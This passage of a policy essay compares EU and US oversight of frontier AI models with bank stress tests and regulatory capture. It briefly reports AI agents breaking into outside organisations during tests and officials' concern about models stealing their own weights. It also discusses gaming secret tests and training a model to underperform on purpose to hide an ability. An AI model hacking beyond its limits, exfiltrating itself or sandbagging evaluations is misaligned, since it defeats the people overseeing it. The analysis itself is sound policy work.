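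This is an informal regulatory expectation at an early stage. No rule forbids a broad marginal-risk clause, but a developer that has one now knows officials dislike it. Meta can read the summary too, but it can't ask the chair whether a rival's release of a model that helps users hack would count as exceptional, or hear officials' answers when others ask. It could still email the AI Office or request a meeting, so its disadvantage is smaller than that of American developers who weren't invited to read the White House framework.

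### The year without fines

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The first year was supposed to give companies time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

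Cooperation worked less well when a company had little reason to answer. The Commission informally asked some developers how they complied with copyright rules and got no reply. It also struggled to get access to models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was only testing the company's newer Mythos 5 by September, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In between, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a public hearing during that time, citing short notice.

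The new enforcement powers had been in force for less than six weeks when ENISA's access became public, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement. The pressure probably helped, but OpenAI had already been discussing access with the Commission in May, before anyone could compel it, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI may have wanted to look more helpful than its rival.

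### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

When the Commission evaluates a model under its new powers, its access may include the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also demand documents and fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) therefore advises developers to decide in advance who will handle a request and who will check the answers.

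The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stopped people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release.

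More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including those that had ignored the informal questions. Accounts differ on whether that figure also covers the safety questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the questionnaires dealt mostly with safety and copyright, while Euractiv counted only the copyright requests. Far fewer companies build models with systemic risk, so sending safety questions to all 30 would have been a much broader inquiry.

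Virkkunen said not every provider had received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. A developer could therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a while, by talking to officials voluntarily. This is convenient for both sides, but the companies that officials watch most closely may have the least formal documentation of their dealings with them.

Talks don't seem to have been enough for two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was in talks with both by 31 July, after their models had broken into outside organisations during tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in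 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

A formal European request tells a developer that it has not done enough, as a rejection does in China, but it has advantages for the company because the questions are in writing and the request is based on a published power. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission has to send another request before it can fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably now know much better what the AI Office thinks was missing, while their competitors know only the general topics from speeches and press reports.

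Officials have also used public warnings. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considered it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents. Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding. Anthropic also gave commitments to get its models back in June, but it did so after an order and had no such procedure to follow.

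As of early December, no fine, recall or other order against a general-purpose model under these powers is publicly known. The AI Office has mostly been gathering information and setting up ways to receive it, including a secure tool for whistleblowers. On 9 October, the scientific panel that advises the office held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

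Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted the documents, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. If he is right, officials treat the code as the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it.

### Late standards and who fills the gap

The Act also relies on technical standards that independent European bodies are supposed to write. These bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has since postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

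Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that such delays leave companies to define compliance themselves. If an agency buys software to detect benefit fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier will write down its own. When somebody later sues, the court will look at that document because there is no other. The Dutch tax authority had no such outside benchmark when its risk-scoring system helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud.

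The essay proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. By this test, developers of general-purpose models are better off than makers of high-risk systems because they already have the code. Parts of the code pass easily. For example, an official can count five days from the date a developer learned of a breach, even if the two sides dispute that date.

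The code does worse on the most important question, how much risk is acceptable. A signatory defines its own risk levels and the criteria for accepting them, and has to justify both to the AI Office. Officials can reject a weak justification, but they start from the company's proposal. This follows the advice to begin with principles and add detail later. It also has the weakness the essay describes, which is that the first few frameworks officials accept will probably become the standard for everyone else.

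Defenders of the European approach can reply that the public at least knows what the companies have to justify. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with nearly 1,000 participants. Anyone could read the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), although only participants and observers could send written comments. The Commission will review the code at least every two years. The White House, by contrast, still refuses to publish its framework.

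The reply is convincing about the text of the code but less convincing about how officials apply it. A critic can quote a measure that looks too weak, but can't check whether the AI Office accepted a poor excuse for missing it, because the developer's evidence and the office's reaction are mostly confidential. Some of that secrecy protects information that would help attackers. The questions in the August requests are much less sensitive than the answers, so the AI Office could publish the questions in full, as American state bank regulators did with their questions about AI.

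## Secret tests, published tests and gaming

Publishing test questions for an AI model is riskier than publishing the AI Office's questions about what a company does. Suppose officials send a chatbot 400 requests to check whether it refuses to help with hacking. A developer that has seen the list can train its chatbot to refuse those 400 and leave it just as useful to hackers who word their requests differently. But if the list is secret, a careful developer has to guess how strict the test is, and may make its chatbot refuse a lot of ordinary programming work to be safe.

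Bank regulators have argued over the same dilemma for years. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much the largest US banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Fed uses the results to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank needs. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the Fed's models measured badly. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail the test unexpectedly, which would be costly.

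### What a bank does with and without the answer

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, turned this argument into a game between one regulator and one bank. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate from its stress-test model. The bank would like to hold the risky asset whatever its value, because other people bear part of the losses. Society gains only if the asset would keep enough of its value. The game has five steps:

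1. The regulator announces a pass mark and says whether it will reveal its estimate.
2. The bank learns the asset's true value, and the regulator gets its estimate.
3. The regulator reveals the estimate or keeps quiet, as it promised.
4. The bank chooses an asset.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

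A bank that has seen the estimate knows the test result in advance. In the paper, gaming means that the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough, even if it knows the estimate is wrong and the asset would do badly in a crisis.

Without the estimate, the bank buys the risky asset if p × u is at least (1 − p) × c, where p is its chance of passing, u is its gain from holding the asset and c is its cost of failing. If u is 1 and c is 3, the bank needs a 75% chance of passing. Sound assets are more likely to get good estimates, so the bank buys only assets above a certain value. Secrecy makes the bank use its own knowledge, but a bank that is too afraid of failing will also turn down assets that would benefit society.

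An example with numbers shows how much depends on that fear. It uses the noise pattern from one of the paper's illustrations and sets the bank's gain at 1. The asset's value in a crisis is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and society's gain is that value minus 0.5. With a pass mark in the middle of the scale, an asset worth 0 passes 25% of the time and an asset worth 1 passes 75% of the time. If the regulator reveals its estimate, society gains 42 over 1,000 such decisions, whatever the bank's cost of failing. If it keeps the estimate secret, the results are:

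| Bank's cost of failing | Lowest asset value the bank accepts | Society's gain over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 49 |
| 3 | Buys nothing risky | 0 |

At this pass mark, disclosure is better only if the bank's cost of failing is above about 2.2. But the regulator can also make the test easier. If it lowers the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.25, the bank in the last row buys every asset worth more than 0.5, and society's gain rises from 0 to 109. This reasoning underlies the paper's first main result, that a regulator free to choose the pass mark always does better keeping its estimate secret than revealing it in full.

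The result can reverse when banks differ and the regulator must set one pass mark for all. Suppose half the banks don't mind failing and the other half fear it greatly. Under secrecy, the first half always buy the risky asset, as gamers would, and the second half never do. No pass mark can correct both groups at once, and society gains at most 21 over 1,000 decisions, half of what it gains from disclosure.

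A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. It might promise to tell the bank whenever its estimate is very favourable, and otherwise say nothing. The bank then becomes more careful when it hears nothing, but it will buy a bad asset if the regulator has mistakenly approved it. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, recommends combining this partial disclosure with a hard test for banks that lose little by failing, and using an easy test with no disclosure for banks that lose a lot. The published version (Leitner and Williams, 2023) adds that some disclosure may also be best when capital shortfalls would do little harm.

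AI developers probably differ enough for this to matter. Google could absorb a three-month delay that would ruin a start-up with one product, so a secret test would make the start-up much more cautious. In the paper, though, a bank always knows the pass mark, even when it can't see the estimate. The US framework for frontier models has no published pass mark, so officials can't use an easy one to reassure careful developers.

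The theory also understates the harm full disclosure could do in AI. The bank in the theory can choose among assets but can't change the regulator's estimate of any of them, whereas a developer with the test questions can raise its score directly by training on them. The theory therefore applies better to publishing an AI test's subjects than to publishing its questions.

### When to announce what will be tested

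A regulator with few staff also has to decide whether to announce which risks it will examine. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice to catching speeding drivers. If the police say which roads they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police don't say, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide the chance of a fine is too small to matter.

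Suppose an AI model could have ten dangerous abilities and officials have time to test for two. The developer loses $50 million for each ability on which it fails a test. If officials choose the two at random and keep them secret, each ability has a 20% chance of being tested, so leaving one unfixed costs the developer $10 million on average. If fixing each ability costs $5 million, the developer fixes all ten. It would fix only the two being tested if officials announced their choice beforehand.

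If each fix costs $20 million, the developer fixes nothing under a secret test, because the expected loss is only $10 million per ability. If officials announce which two abilities they will test, the developer fixes those two. Lazear concluded that incentives need to be concentrated on people for whom the right action is difficult or expensive, and that for students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test requires. A larger penalty can also lead the developer to make fixes, even if the test stays secret. With a penalty of $150 million, the expected loss is $30 million per ability, so the developer fixes all ten.

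Schools offer some evidence that people respond to predictable tests. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger part of earlier state tests. This suggests that teachers concentrated on those standards, though it doesn't show how much the students would have learned otherwise. Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed using separate tests to measure students and to judge teachers, because coaching often distorts both measures when one test is used for both. AI officials could similarly give developers a public test for improving their models and keep a different one for deciding what to allow.

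### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Until 2018 the Fed published only a broad description of its stress-test models. From 2019 it gave more information about some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Even before 2019, outsiders could predict much of the results. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared projected losses by bank and type of loan from one test to the next, and found that the 2013 and 2014 results were very closely correlated. A bank could use last year's results as a rough guide to which loans would have high projected losses.

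Banks still complained that their requirements were too volatile. A bank can know that the Fed always expects heavy losses on credit cards and still not know whether its capital requirement will rise by half a percentage point. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that half point is $5 billion of capital.

Industry groups sued the Fed over its opaque stress test models in December 2024, and Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the Fed's later proposal to disclose more. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on the models, on how it designs its hypothetical recession scenarios and on the scenarios it planned to use in 2026. According to KPMG (2025), the proposal would have the Fed publish full documentation of the models by 15 May each year and the draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before. Critics feared that publishing the models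 would invite gamesmanship, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*.

The Fed ran the 2026 test on largely unchanged models while it read the comments. In February it had also voted to keep banks' existing capital requirements until 2027. Governor Michael Barr dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the frozen requirements showed this was already happening.

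The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comment every year on the scenarios and on significant changes to the models. From 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Barr, again the only opponent, said the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, called the tests an increasingly hollow exercise and wanted the Fed to use them to challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital. All the large banks had passed that year's test and then paid shareholders a record amount.

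The stagnation Barr describes also makes gaming more likely, because banks have longer to study a model that the Fed changes slowly. Averaging increases the risk of gaming too, because a bank that takes more risk for one year sees only half the effect in its requirement. But the banks in the test have very different businesses, the condition under which Leitner and Williams found that disclosure could be better. It is too early to measure the effect on banks' behavior, because the Fed has not set any requirement with models revised after public comment.

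Disclosure could also make banks more alike. The Duke University summary warns that even the hypothetical portfolios could become benchmarks that too many banks copy, so that one shock would hurt them all. Similarly, AI developers that train for the same published safety test could end up with the same weaknesses, and a hacker who found a way past one company's safeguards could try it on the rest.

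### Twenty attempts at a secret test

Secrecy protects a test less well if companies can take it many times. If a chatbot must refuse at least 300 of the 400 hacking requests (75%) to pass, one that would refuse 70% of all such requests should fail. It refuses 280 of the 400 on average, but chance typically shifts the result by about nine either way, so it passes about 1.55% of the time.

If the developer submits 20 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9845²⁰, or about 27%. With 45 versions, the chance is just over half. The developer can do this without seeing any of the requests, and a version that passes is no safer than the others.

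Real versions of one chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent attempts. But the calculation also leaves out what a developer can learn from each result, as China's developers do after a refusal.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone can raise their score on a secret test without knowing the subject. Suppose the test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and the person submits 101 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. Each set scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less by chance. The person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 52%, and then answers each question as the majority of the sets do. The combined answers score about 66%, but the person would still score only about 50% on new questions.

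### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known evidence of this problem in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because visitors keep asking new questions, a developer can't simply memorise the answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. With 27 independent attempts at the hacking test, the 70% chatbot would have about a 34% chance of passing. To check how much luck mattered, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

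Large developers also got more data to train on. The paper estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the ranking and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. When the researchers added such data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena disputed much of this. It said it had publicly explained its policy on private testing and that any developer could submit more models. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the real ranking. Its best argument was that the highest-scoring of several versions may really be better, just as the basketball player with the best shooting record is usually a better shooter than most. Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind challenged some of the numbers, saying Google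 had sent only one Gemma 3 model for testing before release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

LMArena is right that choosing the best version rewards quality as well as luck, and readers can't tell from the paper exactly how much of any developer's rating came from each. But Llama 4 shows that the ranking could mislead people even without luck. Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, which came second. The version it released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

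### Limits, coarse feedback and fresh questions

The simplest remedy is to limit attempts. The limit has to apply to the company, because otherwise a developer can rename a version and start again. Officials should also record every attempt, including those the developer withdraws. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to limit the number of private versions and to publish all their scores.

Officials who want to allow many attempts can raise the pass mark. Requiring 309 refusals out of 400 brings the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes back down to about 1.5%. But the higher mark also hurts good developers, because a chatbot that would refuse 80% of all hacking requests fails about 8% of the time, up from less than 1% at the old mark.

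Coarse feedback makes each attempt less useful. If officials say only whether a submission passed, the person with the random answers learns almost nothing, because nearly every set fails. An honest developer also learns less about what to fix, so officials might name the type of request that caused the failure without giving a score or quoting any requests. Leitner and Williams recommend similar partial disclosure for some banks.

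Testing on new requests helps most. Suppose officials retest the version that passed, using 400 new requests. If a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot with a true rate of 70%, the chance of getting one through falls from 27% with one round to about 0.4% with two. A single chatbot with a true rate of 80% still passes both rounds about 99% of the time. The drawback is that experts have to write new requests as difficult as the old ones, or a chatbot could fail because its second test was harder.

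The same methods work on tests where a low score is good, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer. A developer could submit 20 versions and hope that one looks weak enough, or train the model to do badly on purpose. New questions would expose a version that scored low by luck, but they might not expose deliberate underperformance, since a model trained to hide an ability may hide it on those questions too.

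### A public threshold with a secret test

Officials can publish the threshold for examining a product and keep the examination itself secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) recommends this for frontier models and cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, those rules set public thresholds for computer hardware and encryption key length, while the government's methods of assessing products stayed classified.

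In the early 1990s, American companies could readily export encryption products with 40-bit keys but had much more trouble exporting those with longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. An engineer could tell whether a product's key was short enough to export readily by counting its bits, without knowing anything about the NSA's ability to break codes.

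Companies then designed products to fit the threshold. Many sold customers abroad a version with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. Lotus instead used 64-bit keys in its international software but gave the NSA 24 of the bits in encrypted form, so the agency had only 40 left to find. Both approaches met the government's requirement, but the 40-bit keys left customers with weak protection against everyone else.

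For AI, the usual public threshold is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and several American proposals have used 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which is a big advantage over a classified threshold based on what the finished model can do. De Mooy calls compute a screen rather than a definition of risk, because developers can stay below a compute threshold in several ways.

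A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10²⁶ calculations, just above the American threshold. If the developer stops at 16 trillion tokens, the model uses 0.96 × 10²⁶, avoids the review and is almost as good.

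Better methods have the same effect even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need a quarter of that in two years. Officials could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many weaker models that use older methods.

A developer can also add abilities after the main training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting a score, can make it much better at hacking for relatively little extra compute. Training on answers from a stronger model can do the same. If the rule counts only the compute used in the main run, the developer can stop that run below the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards. Even if the rule counts all training compute, a developer could train several specialised models, each below the threshold, and sell them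 as one product.

De Mooy therefore wants officials to combine a public threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for major changes after training, and to be able to update the criteria. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. This makes staying just below the threshold less useful, but it also means that a developer below it can't be certain that the Commission won't designate its model.

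## Inconsistent decisions and regulatory capture

Officials who can designate a model below a published threshold can also treat two similar developers differently. This is hard to show, because counts of outcomes are weak evidence of it. For example, two bank examiners might each visit 100 banks and apply the same standard, downgrading every weak bank and no others. If the first finds 30 weak banks and the second finds 10, the first will look three times as harsh. If the second had also downgraded 30 banks, the two would look equally strict, even though 20 of the banks the second downgraded were healthy.

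### The same bank, two examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the confidential CAMELS ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same American banks between 1996 and 2010. After a 1994 law, the two sides took turns examining most state-chartered banks. The comparison is fair because they alternated on a fixed schedule, so a bank in trouble was no more likely to be examined by one side than the other.

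Both sides used the same rating scale and were supposed to apply the same rules, but federal examiners were much tougher:

| Rating changes | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades at Federal Reserve member banks | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at other state banks | 60% | 40% |
| Downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
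| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

If federal and state examiners had been equally strict, each would have made about half of the changes in every row. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Most examinations did not change a bank's rating, so the average effect was small. Over the first two rounds, ratings worsened by about 0.07 points after a federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 after the state examination that followed.

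When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less, although their lending grew just as fast. Some began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If they did this to look healthier, the true difference in strictness is larger than it appears from the ratings.

State examiners' leniency seems to have been costly. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider where a state's bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. In states with wider gaps, banks had also repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis by September 2012, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts.

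The study also found that a bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if its earlier gap had been one standard deviation wider. That result is weaker than it looks because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so federal toughness may have affected both the gap and the label. Failures and asset sales are better evidence because they don't depend directly on a rating. Even so, federal examiners may have noticed weak banks sooner, and the state examiners' leniency may not have made those banks any weaker. The researchers acknowledged that they could not establish the cause. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* they wrote only that it may.

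The local economy explained more of the gap between state and federal examiners than any other factor tested. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, state examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, probably because they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. Some voters might approve of that leniency. The rotation shows that two officials disagreed about the same bank, but deciding which of them was right requires a separate judgment.

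### Comparable models, different treatment

More than 100 security experts made a similar complaint about AI when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most powerful models in June 2026. They signed an open letter arguing that these models were not uniquely good at finding software flaws, according to *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* (Duque, 2026). If they were right, officials had left comparable models on the market.

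This would be unfair only if the cases were alike in everything that matters, and officials may have had good reasons to treat Anthropic differently:

| Possible reason | What would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass unlocked abilities that other models lack | Results of the same test on rivals' models | Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, but neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment |
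| A hostile group had access to Mythos | Records of who used it, and how | Press reports. Anthropic says officials didn't mention Chinese access when discussing the controls |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem | A record of the calls on 12 June | Conflicting accounts from the two sides |

Officials also had less power over some of the comparable models. Kimi K2.7 could write the same demonstration as Fable, but its developer is a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department can't order it to withdraw the model.

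OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a closer comparison. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch but issued an order against Anthropic. Timing could justify the difference, since Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. OpenAI had also agreed to the request, so officials didn't need an order. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that by August both companies had "chafed at what they see as an inconsistent approach" to safety reviews. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

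The White House framework also treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, differently. Advisers told companies in August that the government would not run the voluntary tests on them for now, 高 reported. Developers can't recall these models once people have copied them, so officials have more reason to examine them before release than to examine models that stay on a company's servers. The exemption would still make sense if open-weight models were well below the threshold for review, but the threshold is classified. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early limits on open models, and all three were at the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether officials exempted these models because of their lower risk or because of the campaign.

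Researchers couldn't repeat the banking study on frontier AI because there are too few decisions. Suppose two government offices took turns reviewing models, and one made 62% of the decisions to restrict a release, matching federal examiners' share of downgrades in the banking study. Researchers would need about 134 restrictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 new frontier models a year, reaching that number would take nine years even if officials restricted every model.

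Inconsistent decisions would come to light faster if both offices assessed every model. The NSA and CAISI, for example, could each score the same model and record the result before discussing it. A few large disagreements would show officials where their criteria were unclear, although the scores alone wouldn't show which office was right.

### Capture through information

Inconsistent decisions are more worrying when they keep benefiting the same companies, which can be a sign of regulatory capture. Capture doesn't require bribery, because companies can also influence officials through the information they supply, the jobs they may offer later and the outlook the two sides come to share.

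Officials depend on companies for information because the companies know their own products best. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government was negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. Such talks are a sensible way to learn what is technically possible. They become capture when officials have no other way to check what they hear and so adopt a company's account of what is safe or practical as their own.

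The banking study has some indirect evidence of this. Agarwal and colleagues found that state banking departments were closer to federal strictness if they spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. State examiners were also relatively softer on privately owned banks than on publicly traded ones, whose share and bond prices give examiners another source of information. The examiners may have had other motives, since private banks are more likely to have local owners. But the pattern is what one would expect if examiners accept more of what a bank tells them when they know less and have fewer outside sources.

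### Capture through jobs

The usual story about the "revolving door" is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them later. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. US law has only a one-year waiting period before some examiners can take pay from a bank they supervised.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for a US banking regulator to track their moves between government and private jobs from 1988 to 2013. Departures to the private sector rose with the number of severe enforcement orders, and arrivals from the private sector rose about six times as much. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have left for the private sector when and where their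 agency was punishing banks severely.

They thought this fitted what they call "regulatory schooling" better. Tough or complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable, so people join an agency to learn the rules and later sell that knowledge to companies. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern among the states, where examiners were tougher if more of their colleagues had found jobs in finance. In a 2012 version of their study, they had named industry capture as a partial explanation for why some states were lenient, but by 2013 they had found no support for a revolving-door explanation.

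This is good evidence against the idea that the revolving door makes whole agencies lenient, but much weaker evidence about individuals. An official could do a favour for one bank while the agency was issuing more orders than ever, and the study counted only severe public orders, so it would miss a finding that an examiner quietly dropped. Lucca and colleagues warn against treating their results as conclusive. They also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. That study found that commissioners who later took industry jobs had supported the industry more in their final year.

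*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) sets out the more benign view that moves between agencies and industry help agencies attract skilled people. Agencies already struggle to keep them. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. An office that needs experts on frontier models would probably find recruitment even harder if those experts could never return to the industry.

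Regulatory schooling creates a different problem when the criteria are secret. A former official who knows roughly where a classified threshold lies, or which arguments persuaded the reviewers, has knowledge that a developer can't get from a published document. Rules on classified information limit what the official may pass on, but not the use of judgement gained from applying the criteria. Publishing the criteria would make that experience less valuable, so some officials may have a personal interest in keeping them vague. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced anyone working on the US framework.

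### Capture through a shared outlook

Officials can also adopt an industry's view of itself without expecting anything in return. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hired David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to examine how it supervised other banks. According to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*, Beim found that the New York Fed discouraged independent thinking and that staff who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". He thought it was "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks".

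Data on careers would miss the problem Beim described. An examiner who expects colleagues to dismiss a concern may never write it down, even if he has no wish to work for a bank. The concern then appears in no rating or enforcement order. But Beim's report covered one institution, shortly after a crisis that had made many past decisions look bad, and it had no comparison group like the one in the rotation study. It is convincing about how supervisors could fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they did.

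Small banks saw the report as confirmation of an old complaint. In *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), their trade group, ICBA, complained that regulators deferred to the largest banks and "their teams of compliance lawyers" while being quick to go after local ones. The group has an obvious interest in saying this, but the rotation study gives the claim some support. Compared with federal examiners, state examiners were about 30% more lenient towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. But the study's banks were mostly small, averaging under $200 million in assets in 1996, so it can't settle whether regulators deferred to the largest banks.

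### Who has read the American framework

The dispute over the US framework for frontier models is partly about the same advantage for large companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 3 August 2026 the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went through it with officials. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's conversations.

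On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on the letter under a headline that described the companies that had read the rules as "the big ones".

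A company that has read the framework can try to shape its text as well as prepare for a review. Three weeks after the letter, six large companies signed a four-point safety plan following a meeting with the president, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plan focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls. Both may well improve safety, but a company with thousands of employees can afford them more easily than a start-up can.

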